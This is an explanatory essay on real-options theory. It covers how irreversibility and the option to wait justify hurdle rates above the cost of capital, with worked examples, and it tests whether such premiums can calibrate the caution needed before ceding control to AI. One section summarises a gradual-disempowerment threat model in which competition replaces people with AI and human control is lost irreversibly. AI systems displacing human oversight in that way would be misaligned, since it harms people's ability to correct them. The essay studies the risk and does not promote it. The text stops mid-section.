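# Corporate hurdle rates as a yardstick for the premium on irreversible choices, including ceding control to AI

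## Hurdle rates, irreversible choices and the argument that links them

A hurdle rate is the lowest expected rate of return at which a firm will approve a project. Companies use hurdle rates to decide whether to build a plant, open a mine or replace a fleet of trucks, and many set the rate well above what their lenders and shareholders require. Economists have several explanations for the gap. One, which took its modern form in the 1980s and early 1990s, is that most big investments are irreversible, meaning the firm cannot get its money back. A firm that commits when it could have waited gives up the chance to learn more first, so it makes sense for it to want a higher return as compensation.

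Given this explanation, some readers have been tempted to use the gap to measure how much extra benefit anyone should want before doing something they cannot undo. They reason that managers make irreversible choices for a living, so the extra return managers insist on might be a guide for other people's choices. The most ambitious use of the idea is to estimate how much better things would have to look with AI systems making important decisions before people should hand those decisions over for good.

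### A small project in numbers

Suppose a bakery can buy an oven for $1,000. It expects the oven to bring in $1,120 one year from now and then be worthless. Half of the bakery's funding comes from a bank that charges 4%, and half from shareholders who expect 12%. Its cost of capital is the average of these two rates, weighted by how much each source supplies, which comes to 8% (ignoring tax).

Money that arrives in a year is worth less than money today, and the cost of capital determines how much less. At 8%, the 1,120 is worth 1,120 / 1.08 = 1,037 now. Subtracting the price of the oven leaves 37. This is the project's net present value, meaning its discounted future receipts minus its cost. The textbook rule is to invest whenever net present value is above zero.

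A project's internal rate of return is the discount rate at which its net present value is zero. For the oven it is 12%, since 1,120 / 1.12 = 1,000. Because this project has a single payment followed by a single receipt, comparing the 12% with the 8% cost of capital leads to the same decision as the net present value does. But if the bakery has a hurdle rate of 15%, it will turn the oven down and pass up the 37 dollars. The wedge, meaning the hurdle rate minus the cost of capital, is 7 percentage points.

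Under the textbook rule, the bakery has made a mistake. But the rule has odd consequences when taken literally. McDonald (1998), in *Real Options and Rules of Thumb in Capital Budgeting*, imagines a plant that costs 500 million dollars and will produce cash with a present value of 500.001 million. Its net present value is 1,000 dollars, so under the rule the firm should build it. McDonald remarks that finance students tend to find this troubling, though they often cannot say why.

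### The option to wait

One good reason to be troubled is that the firm could build the plant later. Pindyck (1990), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*, argues that the usual rule fails when the spending is irreversible and the firm can postpone it. Irreversible spending is more common than it may sound. A steel plant can only make steel, so if demand for steel collapses, other steelmakers will not pay much for the plant. Money spent on advertising cannot be recovered. Even office computers, which any business could use, sell for well below their purchase price when nearly new. Firms can usually postpone investments too, although a firm may have to move at once if a rival is about to enter a market with room for only one seller.

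In their 1994 textbook *Investment under Uncertainty*, Dixit and Pindyck calculate the value of being able to wait before investing. In their example, a firm can build a factory for $1,600 that will make one widget a year forever, starting immediately. A widget sells for $200 today. Next year the price will either rise to $300 or fall to $100, with equal probability, and then stay there permanently. The interest rate is 10%.

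Take building now. From next year on, the expected price is 0.5 × 300 + 0.5 × 100 = 200. A payment of 200 every year forever, beginning in a year's time, is worth 200 / 0.10 = 2,000 today. Add this year's sale and subtract the cost:

−1,600 + 200 + 2,000 = 600

Now take waiting a year. If the price falls to 100, the factory will be worth 100 + 100 / 0.10 = 1,100 at that point, which is less than it costs, so the firm will not build. If the price rises to 300, the firm will pay 1,600 a year from now, equivalent to 1,600 / 1.1 = 1,455 today, and will receive a stream of payments worth 300 / 0.10 = 3,000 today. That happens half the time:

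0.5 × (3,000 − 1,455) = 773

Both numbers are positive, and the textbook rule would have approved the factory. But waiting is worth 773 − 600 = 173 more, so the firm should be willing to pay up to that much for the ability to postpone.

The 173 combines two gains from waiting and one loss. By waiting, the firm avoids the bad outcome in which it has paid 1,600 for something worth 1,100. That loss of 500 would come a year from now with a probability of one half, so avoiding it is worth 227 today. The firm also keeps its 1,600 for another year, which saves 145 in interest. But it misses the sale of one widget for 200. The total is 227 + 145 − 200, or 173 after rounding. A large enough first-year sale or a small enough fall in price would have made it better to build at once.

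The result depends on both of Pindyck's conditions. If the firm had to build now or never, it should build, because building is worth 600 and not building is worth nothing. If it could resell the factory for the full 1,600 as soon as the price fell, building now would be worth 827, and waiting would be pointless. The result does not depend on risk aversion. Pindyck assumes that investors can diversify the price risk away, and shows that a firm that hedged by selling widgets in advance would still do better to wait.

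His own version of the factory halves every sum of money, so it costs $800 and is worth $1,100. He then calculates that the cost would have to fall to $642 for the firm to build at once. At that price, the factory is worth 1.71 times its cost. This is the option multiple, the ratio of a project's value to its irreversible cost at which acting now becomes better than waiting. The $458 difference between value and cost is the irreversibility premium, which equals the value of the option the firm gives up by building. A factory bought for $642 would have an internal rate of return of about 18.5%, so a firm with a 10% cost of capital and an 18.5% hurdle rate would get this particular decision right, even if nobody there knew about option values.

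### The calibration argument

That last observation makes it possible to read a hurdle rate backwards, as a sign of how much a firm cares about irreversibility. Spelled out, the argument goes:

1. Firms demand expected returns well above their cost of capital.
2. In the theory of investment under uncertainty, irreversibility justifies such a demand.
3. The observed gap therefore measures the premium that practised decision-makers put on irreversibility.
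4. A similar premium should apply to other irreversible choices, such as ceding control to AI.

Researchers can check whether firms demand such returns by comparing hurdle rates from surveys and company statements with a cost of capital computed from market data. The evidence that firms do is fairly solid. The Reserve Bank of Australia's *Why Are Investment Hurdle Rates So Sticky?* (2021) reports that Australian firms have spoken of hurdle rates of 12–15% or more, unchanged for many years. Meier and Tarhan surveyed 127 companies and found hurdle rates about 5 percentage points above the cost of capital.

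The claim that irreversibility justifies the gap rests on mathematics and some judgement about whether the inputs are realistic. In standard models with plausible inputs, benefits often need to be about twice the cost before a firm should invest. McDonald converts such multiples into hurdle rates. In one of his cases, investors require 12%, the project's cash flows are not expected to grow, and volatility (the standard deviation of yearly proportional changes in the project's value) is 40%. The firm should then wait until the project is worth 2.0 times its cost, which for a project that lasts forever means a hurdle rate of 24%. He also tested how well a firm would do if it applied a flat 20% hurdle to many kinds of projects without calculating any option values. Such simple rules generally captured at least half of the value of the option to wait, and often as much as 90%. A high hurdle rate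 can therefore be a sensible habit, though McDonald does not try to explain how firms came to adopt it.

The third step seems most open to doubt, because a good reason for doing something need not be the reason people do it. Dixit (1992), in *Investment and Hysteresis*, noted that firms hold off investing until prices are far above long-run average cost, and that they stay in business through long stretches of operating losses. He offered option theory as an explanation for both. But managers might also set high hurdle rates because they distrust their subordinates' forecasts or have more projects than people to run them. To separate these causes, we need to know whether the gap is larger in firms whose investments are harder to reverse, what reasons managers give, and whether people in experiments wait when waiting is optimal under the theory.

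Comparisons between firms give the option explanation some support. *The Cross-Section of Hurdle Rates for Capital Budgeting*, by Jagannathan, Meier and Tarhan, first tests the capital asset pricing model, the standard way to estimate the return shareholders require from how closely a share moves with the market. The model explained only 10% of the variation in hurdle rates between firms, while variables that stand in for the benefits of waiting explained 35%. However, the waiting in this paper is for potentially better investment opportunities. A firm short of engineers might put off a project to keep them free for a better one, even if it could resell every part of the first.

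Even if irreversibility caused the whole gap, a firm's actual hurdle rate would be a loose guide to the right one. In McDonald's case where the ideal multiple is 2.0, a firm that used any multiple between 1.52 and 2.92 would keep at least 90% of the option's value. That range corresponds to hurdle rates of about 18% to 35%. Competition would therefore do little to push a firm from either end of the range towards the middle.

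The premium implied by a hurdle rate also depends on how long the project lasts. If the bakery applies its 15% hurdle to an oven that costs 1,000 and works for a year, the oven must bring in 1,150. At the bakery's 8% cost of capital, those receipts are worth about 6% more than the oven cost. If the oven works forever, the same hurdle requires receipts of 150 a year, which are worth about 88% more than it cost. Anyone applying a corporate premium to a different kind of choice has to decide which of these premiums to use.

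Economists have long applied this reasoning outside business. Environmental economists use the term quasi-option value for the value of the information gained by postponing an irreversible choice. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter of a manual on cost-benefit analysis, explains it with a forest that could become farmland. Clearing the forest now rules out preserving it later, while preserving it now leaves both options open, and people may discover what the forest is worth before they choose. The chapter adds that there is nothing to gain from delay if waiting will not resolve people's ignorance.

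The reasoning therefore applies well beyond corporate investment, but the numbers do not seem to. The OECD chapter reviews a study of forests in Costa Rica, in which quasi-option value justified more conservation but mattered considerably less than ordinary questions of valuation, such as how much the forests benefit the rest of the world. In another study it reviews, researchers asked 158 people about cleaning up Clear Lake in Iowa. The compensation that respondents implicitly wanted for deciding now, instead of learning for another year, came to more than 75% of their average total willingness to pay. Climate policy is further complicated because governments may be unable to recover money spent on cutting emissions or to reverse the warming that occurs while they wait. For ceding control to AI, the relevant evidence would be about what people could learn by waiting, what they would lose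 by delaying, and whether they can wait at all, none of which hurdle rates measure.

### Ceding control to AI

Ceding control to AI here means giving AI systems decisions that people could not later take back. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how this could happen without any AI system seizing power. It argues that economies and states serve people tolerably well largely because they need people as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. Competition would push firms and governments to replace people in these roles with AI, and each replacement would weaken people's influence over the institution. A state funded by taxes on AI profits has little reason to heed its citizens, and a state with automated security forces need not worry that officers will refuse an order. The paper calls the loss of control "effectively irreversible" because votes, strikes and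 protests, which people normally use to reverse bad decisions, would by then have lost much of their force.

This is an argument from incentives, and people dispute it. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, points out that they all assume uninterrupted progress in AI. Even if the argument is right, it fits the factory example awkwardly. The firm picks a date and builds, whereas in Kulveit and colleagues' account, people lose control through many small shifts. Most of these shifts probably look profitable and harmless on their own, and it is unclear at which of them anyone should ask for a premium. Waiting alone is also risky. A company that keeps strict human oversight may lose out to competitors that drop it, much as a firm that postpones its factory may find that a rival has already taken the market.

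## Theory: why an irreversible project may need to be worth twice its cost

In Dixit and Pindyck's factory example, the firm gets one piece of news after a year, and then the price of widgets never changes again. Most firms keep getting news, and a firm that has waited one year can wait another, so it needs a rule for when to stop waiting. *The Value of Waiting to Invest* (McDonald and Siegel 1982) derives such a rule. Its model, published in a journal in 1986, has become a standard one for irreversible investment and is the source of the idea that a project may need to be worth twice its cost.

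They begin with a public project, a canal through Everglades National Park. As with the forest that could become farmland, the decision to go ahead is the only one that can't be reversed later. The government should therefore build only if the benefits exceed the costs, including the lost value of the park, by a certain margin. The model shows how to calculate that margin.

### The set-up

A firm can pay a fixed cost I at any time and receive a project in return. The cost is sunk, so the firm can never get any of it back. The project's value V, meaning the present value of its future receipts, changes over time according to

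dV = αV dt + σV dz

In a short time dt, the project's value V changes by a predictable proportion α dt plus a random proportion σ dz, where σ is the volatility and dz is drawn from a normal distribution with a mean of zero and a variance of dt. This process is called geometric Brownian motion. The firm always knows the current value of V but can't predict the random part of its changes. If a project is worth $100 today, has no expected growth and has a volatility of 20%, it has roughly a two-in-three chance of being worth between about $80 and $120 a year from now.

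The model also assumes that the opportunity never expires. Percentage changes in V follow the same distribution regardless of V's current value or history, so tomorrow's problem differs from today's only in the value of V. The best rule is therefore to invest as soon as V reaches a threshold that is the same at every date.

Pindyck illustrates the cost of waiting with an apartment building. The owner's rent and the building's appreciation must together equal the return that investors require. Someone who only holds the option to build benefits from the appreciation but receives no rent. This forgone payout, δ, is a yearly proportion of V and equals the required return minus the expected growth rate α. If δ were zero, waiting would cost nothing and the firm would never invest, however valuable the project became. If δ were very large, the firm would in effect have to invest now or never, and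 the ordinary net present value rule would be right.

### Finding the threshold

The original derivation uses stochastic calculus. *A Markup Interpretation of Optimal Rules for Irreversible Investment* (Dixit, Pindyck and Sodal, 1997) gives a shorter one, in which the firm weighs a larger gain against an earlier one.

Suppose the firm decides to invest when the project's value reaches some level H, which is higher than today's V. It will then gain H − I, but at an unknown future date, so it has to multiply this gain by an average discount factor. Under geometric Brownian motion, the factor is (V/H)^b, where b is a number greater than 1. It takes this form because only percentages matter. A climb from 100 to 200 is as likely, and takes as long, as a climb from 200 to 400, so every doubling of the target shrinks the discount factor by the same proportion. The plan is therefore worth

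(H − I) × (V/H)^b

today. Now suppose the firm raises H by 1%. Its eventual gain goes up by 1% of H. The discount factor goes down by about b%, which costs the firm b% of H − I. At the best threshold, which the model calls V*, these two effects cancel out:

V* = b(V* − I), and so V* = I × b/(b − 1)

The project has to be worth b/(b − 1) times its cost, a ratio called the option multiple. The multiple does not depend on today's value V, so a firm that reconsiders halfway will choose the same multiple. It is 1.5 when b is 3 and 2 when b is 2, and it grows without limit as b approaches 1.

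To find b, the model requires that the option earn a fair return. The option pays nothing while the firm waits, so all of its return has to come from changes in its own value. Pindyck shows that an investor could remove the risk by holding the option and selling short the right amount of an asset that moves in step with the project. The combination is riskless and must therefore earn the interest rate r. This gives a quadratic equation,

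½σ²b(b − 1) + (r − δ)b − r = 0

whose positive solution is

b = ½ − (r − δ)/σ² + √{[(r − δ)/σ² − ½]² + 2r/σ²}

For some projects, such as a new product unlike any existing one, no such asset may exist. The same algebra then works with a discount rate in place of r, but Pindyck notes that theory no longer determines which rate is correct.

In the longer derivation, the threshold comes from two conditions on the option at the moment of investing. The first, value matching, is that the option must be worth exactly V* − I, since this is what the firm gets when it gives the option up. The second, smooth pasting, is that one more dollar of project value must add exactly one dollar to the option's value.

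To see why, suppose an extra dollar of project value added only 60 cents to the option's value. A firm at the threshold could wait briefly, gaining a full dollar for each dollar the project rose and losing only 60 cents for each dollar it fell. Waiting would be better than investing, so the threshold must be too low. If an extra dollar added $1.40 instead, the option would be worth less than V − I just below the threshold, so the firm should already have invested.

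### Where the factor of two comes from

McDonald and Siegel calculated the multiple for a range of inputs, assuming that investors are indifferent to risk. They point out that if the project has no expected growth and the variance of its yearly changes (the square of the volatility) equals the interest rate, then b is 2 and the multiple is exactly 2. In their example, the interest rate is 2% and the variance is 0.02, so the volatility is about 14%.

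These numbers are not extreme. McDonald and Siegel put the volatility of the whole stock market at 20%, and a single project is often more volatile than a diversified portfolio. With a volatility of 20% and no growth, the multiple is 2.62 at an interest rate of 2% and 1.86 at 5%. In Pindyck's standard case, the interest rate and payout are both 4% and volatility is 20%, so the multiple is again exactly 2.

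But the required multiple can be far from two. McDonald and Siegel report values from 1.04, for a project with fairly low volatility whose value shrinks by 25% a year, to 26.9, for a project with no growth and a volatility of 100%. Even if the value is expected to fall by 25% a year, a firm facing a volatility of about 32% should wait until benefits exceed costs by about 20%.

Suppose the interest rate is 2%, the multiple is 2, and the project is now worth exactly what it costs, so the firm waits for its value to double. The value stays constant on average, and if it never doubles it eventually dwindles to nothing, so the chance that it doubles must be one half. Doubling would bring a gain of $1 per dollar of cost, but it tends to take so long that discounting halves this gain on average, as a fixed delay of about 35 years would. A one-half chance of a gain worth 50 cents makes the option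 worth 25 cents per dollar of cost, which matches McDonald and Siegel's figure.

Much of the option's value therefore depends on the assumption that the opportunity will stay open for decades. McDonald and Siegel acknowledge that options with a known expiry date are an important omission. A patent that expires, for instance, would be worth less than one that lasts forever.

The premium also need not be proportional to the cost. McDonald and Siegel consider projects whose costs fluctuate too, and they base the firm's decision on the ratio of value to cost rather than the difference, because doubling the size of a project should double its value. If the firm used the difference, it could justify investing simply by drawing up a bigger version of the same project.

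This reasoning depends on uncertainty growing in proportion to the project's value. Dixit and colleagues show that if the size of the shocks is instead fixed in dollars, the premium is also a fixed number of dollars. Suppose the discount rate is 5%, there is no expected growth, and the standard deviation of yearly changes is $20 whatever the project is worth. The premium is then about $63, so a $100 project would need to be worth 1.63 times its cost, but a $1,000 project only 1.06 times.

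### From multiples to hurdle rates

McDonald applies the formula to projects with various discount rates and volatilities. In one case, the interest rate is 8%, investors require 12% from the project, its cash flows have no expected growth, and volatility is 30%. With no growth, the forgone payout δ is the full 12%. The calculation goes:

(r − δ)/σ² = (0.08 − 0.12)/0.09 = −0.444

b = 0.5 + 0.444 + √(0.944² + 0.16/0.09) = 0.944 + 1.634 = 2.58

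b/(b − 1) = 2.58/1.58 = 1.63

If the project costs a million dollars, the firm should wait until it is worth about 1.63 million. The irreversibility premium is about $630,000.

McDonald then converts the multiple into a hurdle rate, using a method that he credits to Dixit's *Investment and Hysteresis*. Let ρ be the discount rate, and suppose the project lasts forever, with cash flows that start at C a year and grow at α. Its value is C/(ρ − α). Its internal rate of return works out to α + C/I. When the project's value reaches the threshold, this return equals

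hurdle rate = α + (ρ − α) × b/(b − 1)

In the case above, this is 0.12 × 1.63, or 19.6%. The table shows this case and three others that McDonald considers, all with an interest rate of 8% and no growth. The last column gives the multiples at which a firm could invest and still get at least 90% of the option's maximum value.

| Discount rate | Volatility | b | Option multiple | Hurdle rate | Wedge (points) | Multiples that keep 90% |
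|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12% | 30% | 2.58 | 1.63 | 19.6% | 7.6 | 1.35–2.12 |
| 12% | 40% | 2.00 | 2.00 | 24.0% | 12.0 | 1.52–2.92 |
| 5% | 30% | 1.51 | 2.96 | 14.8% | 9.8 | 1.91–5.52 |
| 20% | 30% | 4.10 | 1.32 | 26.5% | 6.5 | 1.19–1.53 |

The project with the highest hurdle rate has the lowest multiple, and vice versa, so a firm with a higher hurdle rate is not necessarily more cautious. A firm that demands 26.5% is asking for a premium of only 32% of the project's cost, compared with 196% for a firm that demands 14.8%. When investors require 20% a year, waiting is expensive, so the firm should not hold out for much more than break-even. Its hurdle rate is high mainly because its cost of capital is high.

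The project with a 5% discount rate is unusual because investors could earn 8% without risk. They would accept less only from a project that tends to do well when other investments do badly. A more ordinary project can have the same multiple. If investors require 8% and the cash flows grow at 3%, the forgone payout is again 5% and the multiple is again 2.96.

Working out the premium from a hurdle rate requires the project's expected growth rate as well as the cost of capital. Rearranging the formula shows that the premium, as a fraction of the cost, equals the wedge (the hurdle rate minus the cost of capital) divided by ρ − α. McDonald's calculations include three projects with a discount rate of 8% and a volatility of 30%, whose cash flows shrink by 3% a year, stay level, or grow by 3% a year. Their optimal hurdle rates are 15.8%, 16.7% and 17.8%, and the corresponding multiples of cost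 are 1.71, 2.08 and 2.96. In a survey that recorded only the hurdle rate and the cost of capital, these projects would look nearly identical, although the premium relative to cost is more than twice as large for the third as for the first.

A modest hurdle rate can also imply a large premium. With a discount rate of 5%, a volatility of 20% and no growth, Dixit and colleagues find that b is 2.16, which implies a multiple of 1.86 and a hurdle rate of 9.3%. That hurdle rate is only 4.3 percentage points above the discount rate, but the firm waits until the benefits exceed the cost by 86%.

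### How well simple rules work

Few managers solve quadratic equations to decide when to invest, so McDonald tested fixed rules. Besides the 20% hurdle rate, he tried a profitability index of 1.5, which means investing once the project is worth 1.5 times its cost.

The 20% hurdle rate kept 89% to 100% of the option's value for nine projects with a volatility of 30%, discount rates of 8%, 12% or 16%, and growth between −3% and 3%. The index did somewhat worse, keeping as little as 71% for the project with the lowest discount rate and highest growth.

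The hurdle rate does better here because the multiple it implies varies by project. With no growth, a 20% hurdle rate means investing at 2.50 times cost when the discount rate is 8%, 1.67 times when it is 12%, and 1.25 times when it is 16%. The corresponding ideal multiples are 2.08, 1.63 and 1.43. Both sets fall as the discount rate rises, so a firm that never changes its hurdle rate still adjusts the multiple it requires in the right direction.

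It adjusts them too far, however. At a discount rate of 20%, the hurdle rate equals the cost of capital, so the firm invests as soon as it breaks even and gets nothing from its option to wait. The 20% hurdle also does relatively badly when volatility is only 20%, because the firm waits too long for news that is unlikely to matter much. McDonald suggests that a firm could use whichever of the two rules gives the higher threshold. Except for projects with 20% volatility, this kept at least 85% of the option's value in every case he examined, and usually 95% or more.

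In *How Bad Can Short Termism Be?*, Dobbs applies a similar test to harsher rules. The firm has a 10% cost of capital but uses a 25% hurdle rate, counts only ten years of cash flows, and requires a project to pay back its cost within three years. The payback limit is usually the stricter requirement. McDonald points out that a payback limit of T years is the same as a hurdle rate of 1/T for a project with no growth, so three years corresponds to 33%.

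Even so, for projects with 5% growth and 20% volatility, the firm never loses more than about 20% of the value it could have had. Under the plain net present value rule, it would lose all of that value on projects that are not yet profitable, because it would invest in each one as soon as it was worth exactly its cost. With 40% volatility, the firm loses little by using the harsh rules at almost any growth rate. But on stable projects with shrinking cash flows, where volatility is 5% and growth is negative, it can lose nearly all of the value, because it may wait for an improvement that is very unlikely to come.

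### Why waiting too long usually costs less

These rules can be so crude partly because investing too early loses more than investing too late. In the table's case where the ideal multiple is 2, a firm that invests when the project is worth only its cost, half the ideal value, gets nothing from the option. A firm that waits until the project is worth four times its cost, twice the ideal value, still gets 75% of what the best rule would have given it.

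The formula for the value of the plan shows why. A firm that acts at break-even has a margin H − I of zero, and investing early cannot make up for that. A firm that waits too long is holding out for a bigger margin than it needed. It will probably receive that margin later and may never receive it, but these losses grow gradually as the threshold rises.

Errors in the multiple also lose a smaller share of the option's value when the option is more valuable, which is when ignoring it would lose the most. In the table, using any multiple from 1.91 to 5.52 for the project with a correct multiple of 2.96 loses no more than 10% of the option's value, while the range for the project with a correct multiple of 1.32 is only 1.19 to 1.53. McDonald proves that this pattern holds generally in the model. He adds that the ranges would be narrower if cash flows tended to return to a normal level. The advantage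 of investing late rather than early also depends on the opportunity still being available.

A firm that is unsure how high to set its hurdle rate should usually err on the high side if the opportunity is likely to last. McDonald thinks managers probably copy what seems to work at their own and other companies. Dobbs argues that a rule that costs a firm little can persist for a long time, whatever reason managers had for adopting it. For example, managers might have chosen a 25% hurdle rate because they distrusted optimistic forecasts, and the firm would still have got most of the benefit of waiting.

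Because a firm loses so little value by investing at the wrong multiple of cost, its hurdle rate is a loose guide to the right premium. Suppose three firms each have a 12% cost of capital and projects with no expected growth, but the projects' volatilities are 20%, 30% and 40%. Ideally, the firms would invest when a project is worth 1.33, 1.63 and 2.00 times its cost, respectively. If all three use a 20% hurdle rate, they will invest at 1.67 times cost and keep about 82%, nearly 100% and 96% of the option's value. Someone who assumed the firms had learned this rate from experience would conclude that the right premium was 67% of cost, but it is 33% for the first firm and 100% for the third. The first firm has the most to gain from changing its rule, but for a project now worth exactly its cost, the gain would be only about two cents per dollar of cost, which its managers might never notice.

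## Theory: what raises, lowers or removes the multiple

The multiple of about two comes from a model in which the firm can recover none of its money, has no rivals, gets a working project the moment it pays, knows the odds, and learns just by waiting. Few real projects fit all of these assumptions. Dropping one of them may lower the multiple slightly, bring it down to one, or even bring it below one, in which case a firm should start a project that is expected to cost more than it is worth.

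### Selling the project and buying it later

*Options, the Value of Capital, and Investment* (Abel, Dixit and colleagues, 1996) traces the premium to two options a firm may have, whereas people usually attribute it to irreversibility. The ability to invest later resembles a call option, a right to buy, and the firm is less willing to invest today because doing so uses that option up. If the firm can also sell the project again, investing gives it something like a put option, a right to sell, which makes it more willing to invest. *Expandability, Reversibility, and Optimal Capacity Choice* (Dixit and Pindyck, 1997) explains that irreversibility removes the option to sell, and with it a reason to invest, but does not create the option to wait.

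A partial refund does surprisingly little to restore the incentive to build at once. In the widget example, the factory costs $1,600 and is still worth $1,100 to its owner after the price of widgets falls, so the owner would gain nothing by accepting an offer of $800, half its cost. A buyer would have to promise $1,480, or 92.5% of the cost, to make building at once as good as waiting.

McDonald finds much the same when the project's value moves continuously. A project valuable enough to start would have to lose most of its value before the owner wanted to scrap it, so the right to scrap it is worth little. In his model, a project with a 12% discount rate, 30% volatility and no growth has a multiple of 1.63 if the firm can recover nothing, about 1.48 if it can recover half of the cost, and about 1.29 if it can recover three quarters.

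The option to invest later matters more. Dixit and Pindyck let the cost of new capacity rise over time, as it might if other firms were using up the best land or ore deposits. With the interest rate and the forgone payout both at 5% and volatility at 40%, their formula gives a multiple of 3.30 if the cost stays flat, 2.60 if it rises by 5% a year and 1.54 if it rises by 20% a year. If the cost rises fast enough, the firm must in effect invest now or never, and the multiple approaches 1. The investment is completely irreversible in all these cases, so irreversibility alone doesn't justify a premium.

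### Rivals

When a firm can't invest later on the same terms, it is often because a rival has invested first. *Strategic investment under uncertainty*, a survey of models that combine options with game theory, describes two simple ways to represent this. Rivals may steadily reduce the value of the opportunity, which raises the cost of delay, or one may arrive unexpectedly and take a large part of the market. In both cases, the firm should invest earlier.

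McDonald models both gradual and sudden loss. When a project's cash flows shrink by 20% a year, the multiple is below 1.45 for every combination of discount rate and volatility he considers. For sudden loss, he assumes that the opportunity has a 20% chance of vanishing each year, which adds 20 percentage points to both the interest rate and the forgone payout in the threshold formula.

The table compares the effect of this change with that of being able to recover half of the cost, for the four projects whose multiples appeared in the previous section. The interest rate is 8% and there is no growth.

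| Discount rate | Volatility | Standard multiple | Half of cost recoverable | 20% yearly chance of losing the opportunity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 30% | 2.96 | 2.88 | 1.60 |
| 12% | 40% | 2.00 | 1.74 | 1.57 |
| 12% | 30% | 1.63 | 1.48 | 1.38 |
| 20% | 30% | 1.32 | 1.11 | 1.25 |

The risk of losing the opportunity matters most for the project with the highest multiple. That multiple was high because the firm could wait for decades, which it cannot do if it expects to lose its chance in about five years. Being able to recover half of the cost hardly affects the first project but removes about two thirds of the premium on the last one, where the firm invests soon after break-even and might well want its money back.

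These calculations treat rivals' investment as an outside event, but real competitors choose when to invest, and may do so because they expect others to. *Open-Loop Equilibria and Perfect Competition in Option Exercise Games* (Back and Paulsen, 2009) shows that the investment thresholds in Grenadier's 2002 oligopoly model are an equilibrium only if each firm commits to a plan in advance and follows it whatever the others do. If firms can react, any of them can gain by investing a little sooner and taking the growth that the others were waiting for. The paper also describes an equilibrium in which every firm's strategy is a best response to the others'. In that equilibrium, the option to delay is worth nothing, and all the firms follow the plain net present value rule.

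A firm in a fiercely competitive industry has little reason to demand a premium for giving up the option to wait, so if its hurdle rate is high, the cause probably lies elsewhere. But the firm may have something its rivals can't copy, such as a patent or a good site, and then waiting can still be worthwhile. Competition can also delay investment. If the second firm to enter can learn from the first one's mistakes, each would rather the other went first, and both may wait too long.

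### Projects that take years to build

In the standard model, a firm that sees a high price can start selling at that price immediately. But if a firm needs six years to build a power station and waits for high prices before starting, those prices may be gone by the time it finishes.

Uncertainty can make this delay more expensive. Suppose each unit costs a firm $100 to make, and the firm can shut down its plant whenever the price is lower than that. If the price on completion is equally likely to be $90 or $110, the expected profit is $5 a unit. If it is equally likely to be $50 or $150, the expected profit is $25, because the firm earns $50 at the higher price and shuts down at the lower one. A wider spread of prices therefore raises the expected profit that the firm misses if its plant isn't ready.

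Bar-Ilan and Strange added a construction lag to the standard model in 1996. *Lags, Convexity and the Investment-Uncertainty Relationship* modifies their model so that it has an exact solution. With a short lag, greater uncertainty deters investment, as in the standard model. With a long enough lag, the profit level at which the firm should invest rises and then falls as uncertainty grows. The longer the lag, the wider the range over which more uncertainty speeds up investment. In *Time-to-Build and Capacity Choice*, if the lag exceeds a certain length and the firm does not discount the future, it should build at the same time and on the same scale as it would if it knew the future for certain.

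### Sudden losses and unknown odds

A rival who moves first harms only the firms that are still waiting, but other events, such as a permanent ban on the product, can harm a project after the firm has built it. If a ban has a 20% chance of happening each year and investors can diversify this risk away, the calculation for the multiple is the same as for a rival's arrival. For the project with a 12% discount rate and 30% volatility, the multiple again falls from 1.63 to 1.38.

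But the firm now needs far more income to reach that multiple, because the risk of a ban cuts the value of $1 a year forever from $8.33 (1/0.12) to $3.13 (1/0.32). If the project costs a million dollars, the firm should build once it would earn about $196,000 a year in the original case, $166,000 if a rival might arrive first, and $443,000 if a ban might come at any time. The multiple is the same in the last two cases, even though the risk of a rival lowers the income the firm should require and the risk of a ban raises it.

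Unknown probabilities have a similar double effect. A decision-maker who has several probability estimates and cannot tell which is right faces what economists call ambiguity, or Knightian uncertainty, after the economist Frank Knight. *Irreversible Investment and Knightian Uncertainty* (Nishimura and Ozaki, 2002) studies a firm that judges every plan by the worst estimate it considers plausible.

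They begin with an example that closely resembles the widget factory. Suppose the firm thinks the chance of a price rise could be anywhere from 40% to 60%, and plans for 40%. The value of building now drops from $600 to $400 and the value of waiting from $773 to $618, so the advantage of waiting grows from $173 to $218. Waiting loses less value because a firm that hasn't built loses nothing if the price falls, however likely a fall may be.

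In their continuous model, ambiguity lowers the growth rate that the firm assumes. With a discount rate of 5%, a volatility of 20% and a best guess of no growth, the multiple is 1.86. If the firm can't rule out that profits will shrink by 2% a year, the multiple drops to 1.53. However, the firm applies this multiple to a lower estimate of the project's value, so the yearly profit it requires before investing rises from 9.3% to 10.7% of the cost, and it waits longer. More ordinary risk would instead raise both the multiple and the required profit, to 2.50 and 12.5% at a volatility of 30% with no ambiguity.

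Ambiguity can also make people act sooner. Miao and Wang (2004), in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Option Exercise*, imagine an investor who can pay 145 for a project whose value rises or falls by half in each period. The investor values a payoff one period away at a fifth of its size. The project is now worth 150, so investing immediately would bring a profit of 5. After another rise it would be worth 225, for a profit of 80. If the chance of that rise is one half, waiting is worth 0.2 × 0.5 × 80 = 8, and the investor should wait. An investor who fears that the chance may be only a quarter values waiting at 4 and invests now for the profit of 5.

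Here, investing ends the uncertainty because the investor receives a known sum. In Nishimura and Ozaki's model, investing instead exposes the investor to uncertain profits. Miao and Wang show that the effect of ambiguity depends on which choice has the more ambiguous payoff. They apply the same reasoning to a firm considering closure. The firm may stay open if it knows even less about what it would get by closing than about its prospects if it continues.

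The firm in Nishimura and Ozaki's model also knows no more about the odds after ten years than at the start. In reality, waiting may improve estimates of the probabilities, as the OECD chapter on quasi-option value points out. That would be a further reason to wait.

### Learning by waiting and learning by acting

Widget prices change whether or not the firm builds a factory, so the firm can learn about them by waiting. But a drug company has to run a trial to find out whether a drug works.

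Suppose a drug would cost $100 million to launch and has a one-in-four chance of working. If it works, it will bring in $300 million. Launching it untested has an expected value of 0.25 × 300 − 100, a loss of $25 million. If a $10 million trial would reveal whether the drug works, the company can run the trial and launch the drug only if it passes. The expected value is then 0.25 × (300 − 100) − 10, or $40 million. The company should run the trial now, even though the trial earns nothing by itself and the $10 million can't be recovered, because waiting would only postpone the gain.

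*R&D Uncertainty and Cycles* (Crouzet and Eberly, 2026) compares the two kinds of learning in a single model taken from earlier work by Pindyck. A firm will receive a known payoff when it completes a project, but it is unsure how much more it will have to spend to finish. It can stop at any time but can't recover what it has spent. In one version, the expected remaining cost changes by itself, for example because wages or material prices move. Greater uncertainty then makes the firm more reluctant to start, since the cost may fall while it waits.

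In the other version, the estimate changes only while the firm is spending. If the firm doesn't discount the future, it should now start whenever

expected remaining cost < (1 + ½σ²) × payoff

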